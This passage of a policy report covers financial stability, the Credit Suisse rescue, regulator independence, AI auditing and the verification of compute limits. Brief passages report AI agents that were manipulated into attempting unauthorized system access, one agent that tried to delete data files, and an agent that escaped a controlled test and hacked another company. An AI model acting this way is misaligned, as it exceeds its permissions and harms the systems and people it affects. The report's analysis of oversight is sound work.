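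Most stress tests also estimate each bank's losses separately, so they can miss the forced sales that spread the crisis in 2008. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England instead asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would react to a market shock, then examined what would happen if they all reacted at once.

### Credit Suisse and the plan nobody used

Regulators require the largest banks to prepare for their own failure. A wind-up plan, often called a living will, identifies the services that must continue and explains how the authorities could restructure or close the rest. The banks must also issue bonds that the authorities can convert into shares.

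If the $100 billion bank lost $6 billion, its $5.6 billion of common equity would be gone and its debts would exceed its assets by $0.4 billion. The authorities could then convert $7 billion of its bonds into shares, leaving it with $6.6 billion of equity. Shareholders and bondholders would bear the losses, and depositors could still use their accounts.

Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had such a plan. At the end of 2022 its common equity was 14.1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, well above its requirement. But after years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of that year. They began withdrawing money rapidly again in March 2023, and an emergency credit line of up to 50 billion francs from the central bank did not stop them.

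The plan for Credit Suisse would have wiped out its shareholders, cancelled its riskiest bonds and converted more than 50 billion francs of its other bonds into shares. On 19 March the Swiss authorities instead arranged for UBS, the country's largest bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The government used emergency powers to allow the sale without a shareholder vote. It also guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans and agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses.

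The Swiss regulator cancelled about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds, while the shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received UBS shares. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the cancellation lacked a sufficient legal basis, and the regulator appealed.

Swiss officials had feared that carrying out the plan during a market panic would spread the crisis to other banks. The FSB nevertheless concluded in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) that the international framework was sound, because it had given the officials an alternative they could have carried out. But the FSB also found that Switzerland's ordinary law provided no public backstop to lend to a bank during restructuring, and that converting bonds held by foreign investors raised difficulties under foreign securities laws, especially American ones.

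The FSB had a reason to defend a framework it had designed, and nobody can know whether the plan would have worked. The officials who knew the plan best did not want to rely on it in a crisis. Their choice also left Switzerland with one very large bank instead of two, which will make the next rescue harder. In its October 2026 review, the FSB still found gaps in its members' public backstops (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*).

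### AI as a risk to finance

Banks use AI to detect fraud, assess borrowers and automate paperwork, though they are more cautious about using it for core financial decisions. In June 2026, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* proposed 12 practices for financial firms.

| Area | Practices |
|---|---|
| Running the firm | Oversight by the board; clear responsibilities; AI in the firm's risk management and records; keeping skills and policies up to date |
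| Managing each use of AI | Assessing risk; choosing a suitable model; controlling data quality; understanding how the system reaches its results; testing and monitoring; human oversight |
| Security and suppliers | Preparing for cyberattacks; managing dependence on outside providers |

The FSB describes the practices as a menu, and a small firm or low-risk use may need only some of them. They are not binding, but in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors.

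The final version came out on 15 October and is stricter about AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study in which a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

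A firm could follow all 12 practices and still add to a risk it shares with other firms. Suppose twenty banks each use an AI system with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the systems are independent, it is almost impossible for all twenty to fail together. If every bank has carefully chosen the same system, all twenty may have a 1 percent chance of failing at once. The practices include considering how concentrated a firm's suppliers are, but one bank cannot change which systems the other banks buy.

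The practices also do not cover much of the risk from the most capable models. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB did not develop them to address risks from frontier AI, although some would help firms respond to those risks.

In a letter to the Group of Twenty's finance ministers on 31 August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is governor of the Bank of England, called cyberattacks the most immediate of those concerns. He wrote that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk", as Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026) reports. The danger is greater because many financial firms depend on the same few technology providers.

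Bailey wanted firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt many of them at once and to be able to restore their systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with no working software or data. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, compares this scenario with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the hard drives of financial infrastructure. Recovery could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might rush to withdraw their money.

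The letter also described a risk similar to the one in 2008. AI companies and large cloud providers increasingly invest in one another, so losses at one could spread to others, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). Investors have also borrowed more to buy shares while AI-related prices are high, and some might have to sell if prices fell.

Many countries have no system for managing the release of advanced models, and Bailey called for safe release to become a global priority. The FSB has little power to achieve this because most of its members do not regulate AI developers. In August the FSB (2026) was still considering what it could do within its mandate. Bailey's October letter again listed AI among the main risks, along with government bonds and private credit, and kept the safe adoption of AI on the FSB's agenda for 2027.

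### Capital buffers for AI laboratories

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes applying the post-2008 tools to AI developers themselves. Existing safety policies mostly deal with one model at a time, as bank rules before 2008 dealt with one bank at a time. But a technique that defeats the safeguards on one laboratory's model may also work on similar models elsewhere. The proposal covers models that laboratories use internally, because these are often more capable than released models and subject to fewer rules.

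Under one part of the plan, laboratories and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would look for patterns across laboratories and alert teams of specialists. Under the other part, models would need a buffer similar to the capital that banks hold, but made up of safety measures such as more testing and tighter access controls. Three metrics would determine how large a buffer each model needs.

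The first metric, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is a rough estimate of how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective compute used to train the model, measured in operations. *A* is the model's autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, and *R* is its reach relative to the most widely deployed model, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A powerful model in complete isolation would score zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of *R* for very capable models.

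The second metric, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for less if the experts work for the laboratory or have limited access to the model. The third, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely when people try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

Mehta illustrates the metrics with an invented research agent. About 400 researchers use it, and it also writes code that feeds into other products.

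| Metric | Research agent | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk, best estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Effective Compute-at-Risk, upper estimate | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | 588 weighted hours | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment Robustness Score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

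Regulators would use the upper estimate, so a laboratory that disclosed little would face stricter rules. Here the agent falls into the strictest tier and fails the other two tests. It would lose write access to the code pipeline until an independent audit, and the laboratory could not give it more users or tools.

The strict result is due more to uncertainty about the agent's reach than to uncertainty about its autonomy. Mehta, however, attributes it to the laboratory's incomplete disclosure of the agent's tools, which makes autonomy uncertain. If regulators knew that autonomy was exactly 0.70, the upper estimate would still be 5.25 × 10²⁵. If they knew instead that reach was exactly 0.15, it would be 3.8 × 10²⁵, below the threshold.

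The testing metric gives more weight to independent testing but does not require it. The laboratory's own team spent 1,200 hours on the agent with full access, which count as 360 at a weight of 0.3. A national AI safety institute spent 80 hours with limited access, which count as 32. At these weights, the laboratory could reach 1,000 weighted hours without outside testers if its staff worked for about 3,300 hours. Mehta would discount hours that repeat earlier tests, which should make this harder.

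Under the same proposal, regulators would designate some developers as Systemically Important AI Institutions, by analogy with the largest banks. These would be developers whose failure or compromise could harm the whole AI sector because of their capabilities, their computing power or the number of systems that depend on them. They would face the strictest requirements, while small developers would have little paperwork.

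Requirements would also tighten when the industry's capabilities grew unusually fast. An index, the counterpart to the credit gap, tracks the total Effective Compute-at-Risk of the designated laboratories. But autonomy and reach are relative scores, so the total could miss the shared growth it should detect. If every laboratory doubled the autonomy of its models, each would keep the same score for *A*, and the total would change only if compute or reach did. The index also uses dangerous-capability tests and progress on standard tasks, which might reveal the growth.

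### Setting the thresholds without a history of losses

The Basel Committee could use evidence from many past crises to set its requirements. It compared capital levels with banks' historical losses, and based the thresholds of 2 and 10 points on credit growth before banking crises. The numbers are still imprecise, but regulators can check them against what happened.

AI has no comparable series of losses. Its closest equivalents are incidents such as one in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026) describes the incident. A few incidents of different kinds are not enough to determine whether a model needs 1,000 or 10,000 hours of testing.

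A few years without a disaster would not show that the risk is low either. If five laboratories each had a 14 percent chance of a catastrophic failure every year, independently of the others, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in four years. Four years without a failure would therefore be compatible with a risk that no bank regulator would accept.

Mehta presents the thresholds as placeholders and suggests refining them through a voluntary pilot and exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. These tests could show how quickly a laboratory notices an intrusion and whether different assessors give a model the same score. They would provide much less evidence about how often real failures will happen or how large they will be.

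Mehta acknowledges other limits to the comparison with banking. An auditor can check a bank's assets against its debts, but no comparable calculation exists for a model's capabilities. AI can also change within weeks, while credit booms take years. If a bank's buffers fail, a central bank can lend it money, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a dangerous model has spread. Buffers with invented thresholds could make matters worse if officials mistook them for proof of safety.

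The reporting system is easier to defend because much of it does not depend on the thresholds. If the clearinghouse learns that an attack works on models at two laboratories, it can warn a third without knowing how many hours of testing are enough. The clearinghouse would still need the laboratories to report, and Mehta notes that neither of the American agencies proposed for the role can currently compel them to.

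## Keeping inspectors and regulators independent

Inspectors and regulators sometimes have to report bad news about powerful governments or companies. If those governments or companies can cut the inspectors' budget, dismiss their boss or hire them away, the news may never come out.

In *Regulatory and Supervisory Independence and Financial Stability*, Taylor and Quintyn (2002) identified four things a financial regulator needs to be independent. It must be able to write its own technical rules, such as how much capital a bank must hold. It must be able to supervise banks, including inspecting and penalising them, without interference. Clear procedures must limit who can appoint and dismiss its leaders. It must also have enough control over its budget that nobody can cut its funding to punish it for doing its job.

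A regulator can have some of these powers and lack others. A later summary, *Should Financial Sector Regulators Be Independent?* (Quintyn and Taylor 2004), explains that supervision is hard to protect because much of it happens out of public view. A minister who cannot change a capital rule can still call a supervisor and ask to keep a failing bank open for three more months. Quintyn and Taylor therefore want supervisors to have good pay, protection from personal lawsuits, and fixed rules about when to step in, which leave less to bargain over.

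Political interference has been blamed for worsening most of the major financial crises of the 1990s. In Indonesia, for example, supervisors were reluctant to act against banks linked to President Suharto's family. *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025) describes broader evidence from an index of supervisors' independence in 98 countries from 1999 to 2019. On average, a one-unit rise in the index was associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in banks' non-performing loans, which are mostly loans that borrowers have stopped repaying.

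Central banks' independence in monetary policy showed no such link, so the result probably does not just reflect better government in general. But a country that makes its supervisors more independent may improve them in other ways at the same time, and the index cannot separate the effects. Sowerbutts also cites an IMF finding that supervisors' independence is inadequate in 80 percent of countries. Countries comply less with the principle of independence than with any other Basel principle for supervision.

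### Four powers in four international bodies

A national bank supervisor faces pressure from both the government and the banks it supervises. For international inspectors, both kinds of pressure come from the same states. For example, the states that choose the head of the OPCW and fund it are also the ones it inspects.

| Power | IAEA | OPCW | Basel Committee | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write rules | Member states; the Board approves model agreements | Member states | Members, by consensus | Members, by consensus |
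| Supervise | Its own inspectors; the Board judges | Its own inspectors; member states judge | Officials of other members | Officials of other members |
| Appoint and dismiss | The Board appoints the head for four years, with the General Conference's approval | The Conference appoints the head for four years, renewable once, on the Executive Council's recommendation | Central bank governors and heads of supervision appoint the chair for three years | Members appoint the chair for three years |
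| Control the budget | The General Conference approves it; members pay fixed shares | The Conference approves it; members pay fixed shares | The Bank for International Settlements, owned by central banks, funds the secretariat | The Bank for International Settlements funds the secretariat |

Members hold most of the power in all four bodies, so the staff's independence depends on rules about how members may use that power. Staff independence matters less at the Basel Committee and the FSB, whose staff do not inspect anyone. These two bodies' standards depend more on whether each national supervisor is independent of its government and the banks it supervises.

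The IAEA and the OPCW protect their independence in similar ways. Their heads serve fixed terms, so they can stay in office despite a dispute with a member. Staff are international civil servants, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids OPCW staff to take instructions from any government. Members owe assessed contributions, shares of the budget based largely on the size of their economies, so a government is not supposed to decide each year how much to pay based on its view of the inspectors' work.

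### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In 2000 the members reappointed him by acclamation for a term ending in May 2005. But in February 2002 the United States asked him to resign, and later accused him of poor financial management and destroying staff morale. Bustani has long maintained that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, which could have weakened the case for invading the country.

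The Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* describes two votes against José Bustani, Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In March 2002, an American motion asking him to resign failed in the Executive Council, with 17 votes for, 5 against and 18 abstentions. It needed 28 votes, two-thirds of all 41 members. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, where abstentions do not count. On 22 April, the Conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. If the motion had needed two-thirds of the 98 states taking part, it would have fallen 18 votes short.

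Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that judges had no authority over a political decision by its highest body. The tribunal ruled that ending an official's term early is an administrative decision, even if the motives are political. It called the official reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague".

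In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. It reasoned that officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change if members could remove an organisation's head at will. It accepted that grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. *Casenote*, a legal commentary, considers whether the ruling allowed judges to review the political decisions of an organisation's members.

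The tribunal awarded Bustani the pay he would have earned until May 2005, plus €50,000 in damages. He had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW already had a new head. The organisation had to pay, so the cost fell on all its members, including those that had voted against the dismissal. The ruling makes it more expensive to remove a head unlawfully, but the amount is small for a large country determined to do so.

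Quintyn and Taylor recommend that two bodies take part in dismissing a regulator's leaders. The OPCW already involves two bodies in appointing its head. The same rule for dismissals would have kept Bustani in office, because the Executive Council had refused to act against him.

### Dues that arrive late

Bustani also claimed that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed, but the tribunal did not rule on this. A large member can put an agency under pressure even by paying late.

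Suppose one member owes 22 percent of an agency's yearly budget, every other member pays in January, and the agency spends the same amount each day. If the large member waits until December, the agency runs out of money in the second week of October. It must then use its reserves or postpone work, even though it will eventually receive its full budget.

Members of the IAEA and the OPCW lose their vote only when their arrears reach two years' dues, so a state can pay a year late and still vote. The United States, long the largest contributor to both, has usually paid late in the year, partly because its budget year starts in October. An agency may find it hard to tell whether a late payment is meant as a warning or is just an administrative delay.

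### Whose evidence do inspectors use?

An inspectorate with its own laboratories does not have to rely on a suspected state, or on that state's rivals, to test samples. The OPCW has a laboratory too, and uses approved ones in member states. Staff of both agencies must protect the secrets they learn, which makes governments more willing to admit inspectors. But the same duty stops them from publishing some of their evidence, so outsiders may have to take their conclusions on trust.

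Neither agency has spies, so both often depend on member states for tips about hidden sites. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the IAEA received documents that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. Its experts compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government, and in March 2003 its head told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

The agency could expose the forgery by checking the documents against others, but it has no such defence against a member that withholds true information about an ally.

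### Keeping inspectors who could earn more elsewhere

The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years' service. This prevents officials from staying for life and opens posts to more nationalities. If everyone stayed for the full seven years, a team of 100 inspectors would lose about 14 a year, and the average inspector would have three and a half years' experience. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit already drives away expertise. The limit also means that every inspector will need another job before long, perhaps with a government or company they have inspected.

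An AI inspectorate would find it even harder to keep experts. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say, without citing a source, that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. On these figures, even the lowest-paid of these engineers would earn almost four times as much as the highest-paid inspectors.

An inspector on ordinary civil-service pay might hesitate to anger a company that could later hire them at several times their salary. Paying fifty inspectors $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, which a few rich governments could easily afford. It would be harder to persuade member states to pay inspectors several times as much as the head of the agency.

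### When a regulator serves the regulated

Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to treat an industry's interests as the public's. Quintyn and Taylor trace the idea to a 1971 article by George Stigler, who argued that agencies tend to respond to the best-organised groups. For example, a few large banks will closely study a proposed rule that millions of depositors will never hear of. A captured regulator may write rules mainly to keep the industry's costs down, or quietly exempt individual firms.

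Shielding a regulator from politicians removes one check on it, which can make capture by industry worse. Quintyn and Taylor therefore want independent regulators to explain their decisions publicly, answer to the legislature and accept review by courts. They still regard political interference as the greater danger in banking because of its role in past crises.

Fees from the industry can free a regulator from the government's budget, but they make it dependent on the firms it supervises. They can also dry up in a crisis, when firms are short of money and the regulator has the most to do. Quintyn and Taylor suggest that the regulator and the government set any fees together, and that the regulator build up a reserve.

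An industry can run its own regulator. Companies have the experts and money to do this, and their own body can change its rules faster than a legislature can. They also share an interest in catching a reckless competitor, since one disaster could turn the public against all of them. But they would benefit every day from lenient rules that cost little to follow.

Inspectors can lose their independence when the companies they inspect pay them, as happened with credit ratings. The banks that sold the highly rated mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis generally paid the agencies that rated them, and an agency that gave low ratings risked losing business to a rival.

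### A broker's regulator for AI

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices securities brokers. The industry pays for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Within three days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

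Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release. The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or deceive people. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had proved effective, they would have to go through it before releasing a model in the United States. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models, according to CNN, as cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

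FINRA limits the industry's influence by giving public members a majority on its board. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because public members can also develop conflicts of interest. Instead, they propose that AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral funders would pay the people who define what counts as safe. Organisations with a record of public-interest work would carry out the tests.

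Control over access may matter as much to evaluators' independence as control over money. Nguyen and colleagues point out that evaluators currently see a model only if its developer agrees, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluators back. Nguyen and colleagues propose multiyear agreements that tie a company's funding to access, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either.

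A body with guaranteed access to every leading model before release would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and some of its findings might be dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues suggest public ratings, confidential reports for each company, and classified details for people with security clearance. To keep testers from soon leaving for AI companies, they also want to offer stable careers, and scholarships in return for public service.

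### Who picks, pays and reads the auditors

The White House is considering a regulator but has started with voluntary audits. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team tests that monitoring, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

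The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to hold the first board review by the January date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

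The companies keep almost all of Taylor and Quintyn's four powers. They set the minimum standards and choose and pay the auditor, and their own directors read the results. The four layers don't require a company to publish an audit or show it to the government. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duty and has no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

Suppose an auditor expects to earn $15 million from a laboratory over five years, but only if its first report is favourable, and a false report has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. By the earlier formula for deterring states, the auditor would be better off reporting honestly only if the penalty for a false report exceeded $135 million, on top of the lost contract. If a public body picked the auditors and paid them from a common fund, a favourable report would bring them no extra work, and most of the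 temptation to falsify one would disappear.

Company-paid audits can still be useful. American companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, but those audits have three supports that the accord lacks: the law requires them for public companies, investors can read the auditor's opinion, and a 2002 law passed after the Enron fraud created a separate body to inspect the auditors.

Some auditors have asked for more rules. The head of the assessment firm Schellman sees a "giant loophole" in the accord (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*) and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both views come from people in the auditing business, and Schellman sells AI audits, so they could gain from stricter requirements. Undercutting is still a real danger,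 because a company that has promised only to hire an auditor can choose the cheapest and least demanding one.

Non-profit evaluators have conflicts of interest too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the movement of people between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. For example, the head of the evaluator Guidelight used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

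The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that the conditions overlook recent employment and pending job offers, and let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. They also cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. These gaps do not prove that any evaluator has changed a result.

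Many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for companies that build them, so a ban on hiring former employees as evaluators could exclude much of the available talent. A ban on taking a job with an audited company for a year or two after the audit would exclude far fewer people, and it would directly address the risk that an evaluator is hoping for a job offer.

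## Checking compliance with rules on AI development

An independent inspectorate for AI would also need something it could measure. Most proposals start with compute, which outsiders may be able to estimate from chips and electricity use.

A rule might, for example, require developers to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations and let inspectors monitor it. To check compliance, other governments would need to know how many suitable chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for. These governments would also have to follow research, because a better training method can produce an equally capable model with less compute.

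### How large is a run above the threshold?

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. Training never keeps a chip fully busy, so assume 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the maximum. The length of a run is then

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second)

A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would take 347 days on 10,000 chips and 35 days on 100,000. Either way it needs about 3.5 million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip working for one day.

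The shorter a training run is, the more often inspectors have to visit. If they came every three months, they would find any run longer than that in progress, but a shorter one could start and finish between two visits. The IAEA checks weapons-usable material every month for a similar reason.

Governments have already written compute thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that both relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical means of checking the figures.

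*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four set thresholds, and the strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The last column of the table applies the assumptions of the example.

| Operations | Where the threshold appears | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
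|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring starts in MIRI's draft agreement | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | Ban in MIRI's draft agreement | 320 |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; ban in one proposal; licensing starts in two others | 3,200 |
| 10²⁶ | American reporting rule, 2023–25 | 32,000 |
| 10²⁷ | Ban in two proposals | 320,000 |

A high compute threshold leaves few sites to monitor, while the lowest one would in principle cover a single server. A fixed threshold is unlikely to suit an agreement for long. Ansari reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. He cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. But better training methods make smaller training runs more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

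### Counting and locating chips

New chips are the easiest part of the rule to check, because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow every AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and that production stop at any factory whose output the inspectors cannot track.

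Inspectors can count chips one by one, as they do fuel assemblies at a power reactor, so the records should match the stock exactly. But the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so even a small gap would matter. If the records missed 1 percent of them, 202,000 chips would be unaccounted for. If these were as fast as the chips in the example, they could finish the run in 17 days.

The research group Epoch AI has tried to trace existing chips through permits, company documents and satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it located only about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15 percent. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but a company may keep its chips in many buildings. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify.

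Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips too, leaving roughly a million untraced. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no legal power to demand answers, so the 15 percent figure is weak evidence of what a treaty's inspectors could find.

An agreement would probably begin with each state declaring what it has, as nuclear safeguards do. Krawec took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate nuclear programmes, looked for an AI equivalent of each, and judged how practical it would be. One equivalent is a hardware inventory, which would list all the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because no international body has the authority to demand one.

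Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and might add a summary of the compute they used if they thought it would help prevent stricter laws. Krawec gives a high rating to a public database of news, research papers, patents and shipping records on AI hardware, modelled on the one that IAEA analysts use. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

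The tools that are easiest to introduce would reveal the least about compliance with a compute threshold. A database of public information can show that a company's account looks odd, but inspectors need an inventory for a figure they can check.

International institutions could check compliance with rules on AI development using existing methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. These checks could start immediately if governments agreed to them.

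Scher and Thiergart also describe a way for chips to prove their location remotely, by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server, since the signal has to travel there and back. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. This method would reveal less to foreigners than a visit, but it needs new chips or an extra processor beside each existing one, and it is only as reliable as the protection of the secret key that identifies the chip.

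### Undeclared data centres

An inventory could be accurate about the chips it lists and still leave out a whole data centre, as Iraq's declarations left out much of its nuclear programme. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of a threshold into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the threshold falls.

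Satellites can reliably find only data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. A site that size needs a large cooling plant, which looks out of place beside a fairly small building. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 chips looks much like a hospital's or hotel's from above.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open research project. Its software recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four small sites are too few to establish an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But deliberate concealment weakens every method of detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out an undeclared site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 100,000 chips could finish the example run in 35 days.

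Electricity records may reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, about as much as 20 American homes. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that power records can pick out small data centres, because millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power. Parshall replies that few businesses draw power as steadily as a training run does. Most use much less at night.

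In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load nearly as steady as a data centre's. About 492,000 American commercial buildings average that much power. If the sample were typical of them, inspectors would have about 3,700 buildings to visit. The sample was not random, so the true number could be quite different. A model of the whole building stock suggests that it is close to zero.

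Power companies have done similar investigations. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that a typical site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 chips. The power company, BC Hydro, compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the thefts by more than 80 percent.

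BC Hydro was searching its own network and had legal backing. A government could use the same method to find companies that break an agreement on its territory. It could use the method against a rival state only if that state handed over its electricity records, and other countries would then have to trust those records. For the hardest cases, Parshall also expects inspectors to need many visits. In many scenarios they would make about 30,000 a year in the United States, similar to the number of workplace safety inspections there.

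A small site poses little threat to the example rule on its own, because 1,000 chips would need nine and a half years for the run. But developers may be able to use many small sites together. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that they will be able to train a large model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. This is one of its four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The others are that algorithms will improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work in detail.

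### Six ways to check what chips are doing

Inspectors who know where chips are still cannot tell by looking at them whether the chips are training a new model or running a finished one (inference). In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of checks on sites that use thousands of chips for months. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a system that used several would still work if one failed.

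| Layer | How it would work | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they have done | Some features are common, but not secure enough against a determined state |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Suitable taps and analysis still need research |
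| Sensors outside the chips | Meters measure power use, and a trusted computer repeats some of the declared work | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and analysis still need research |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready to use |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Ready to use |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other purposes |

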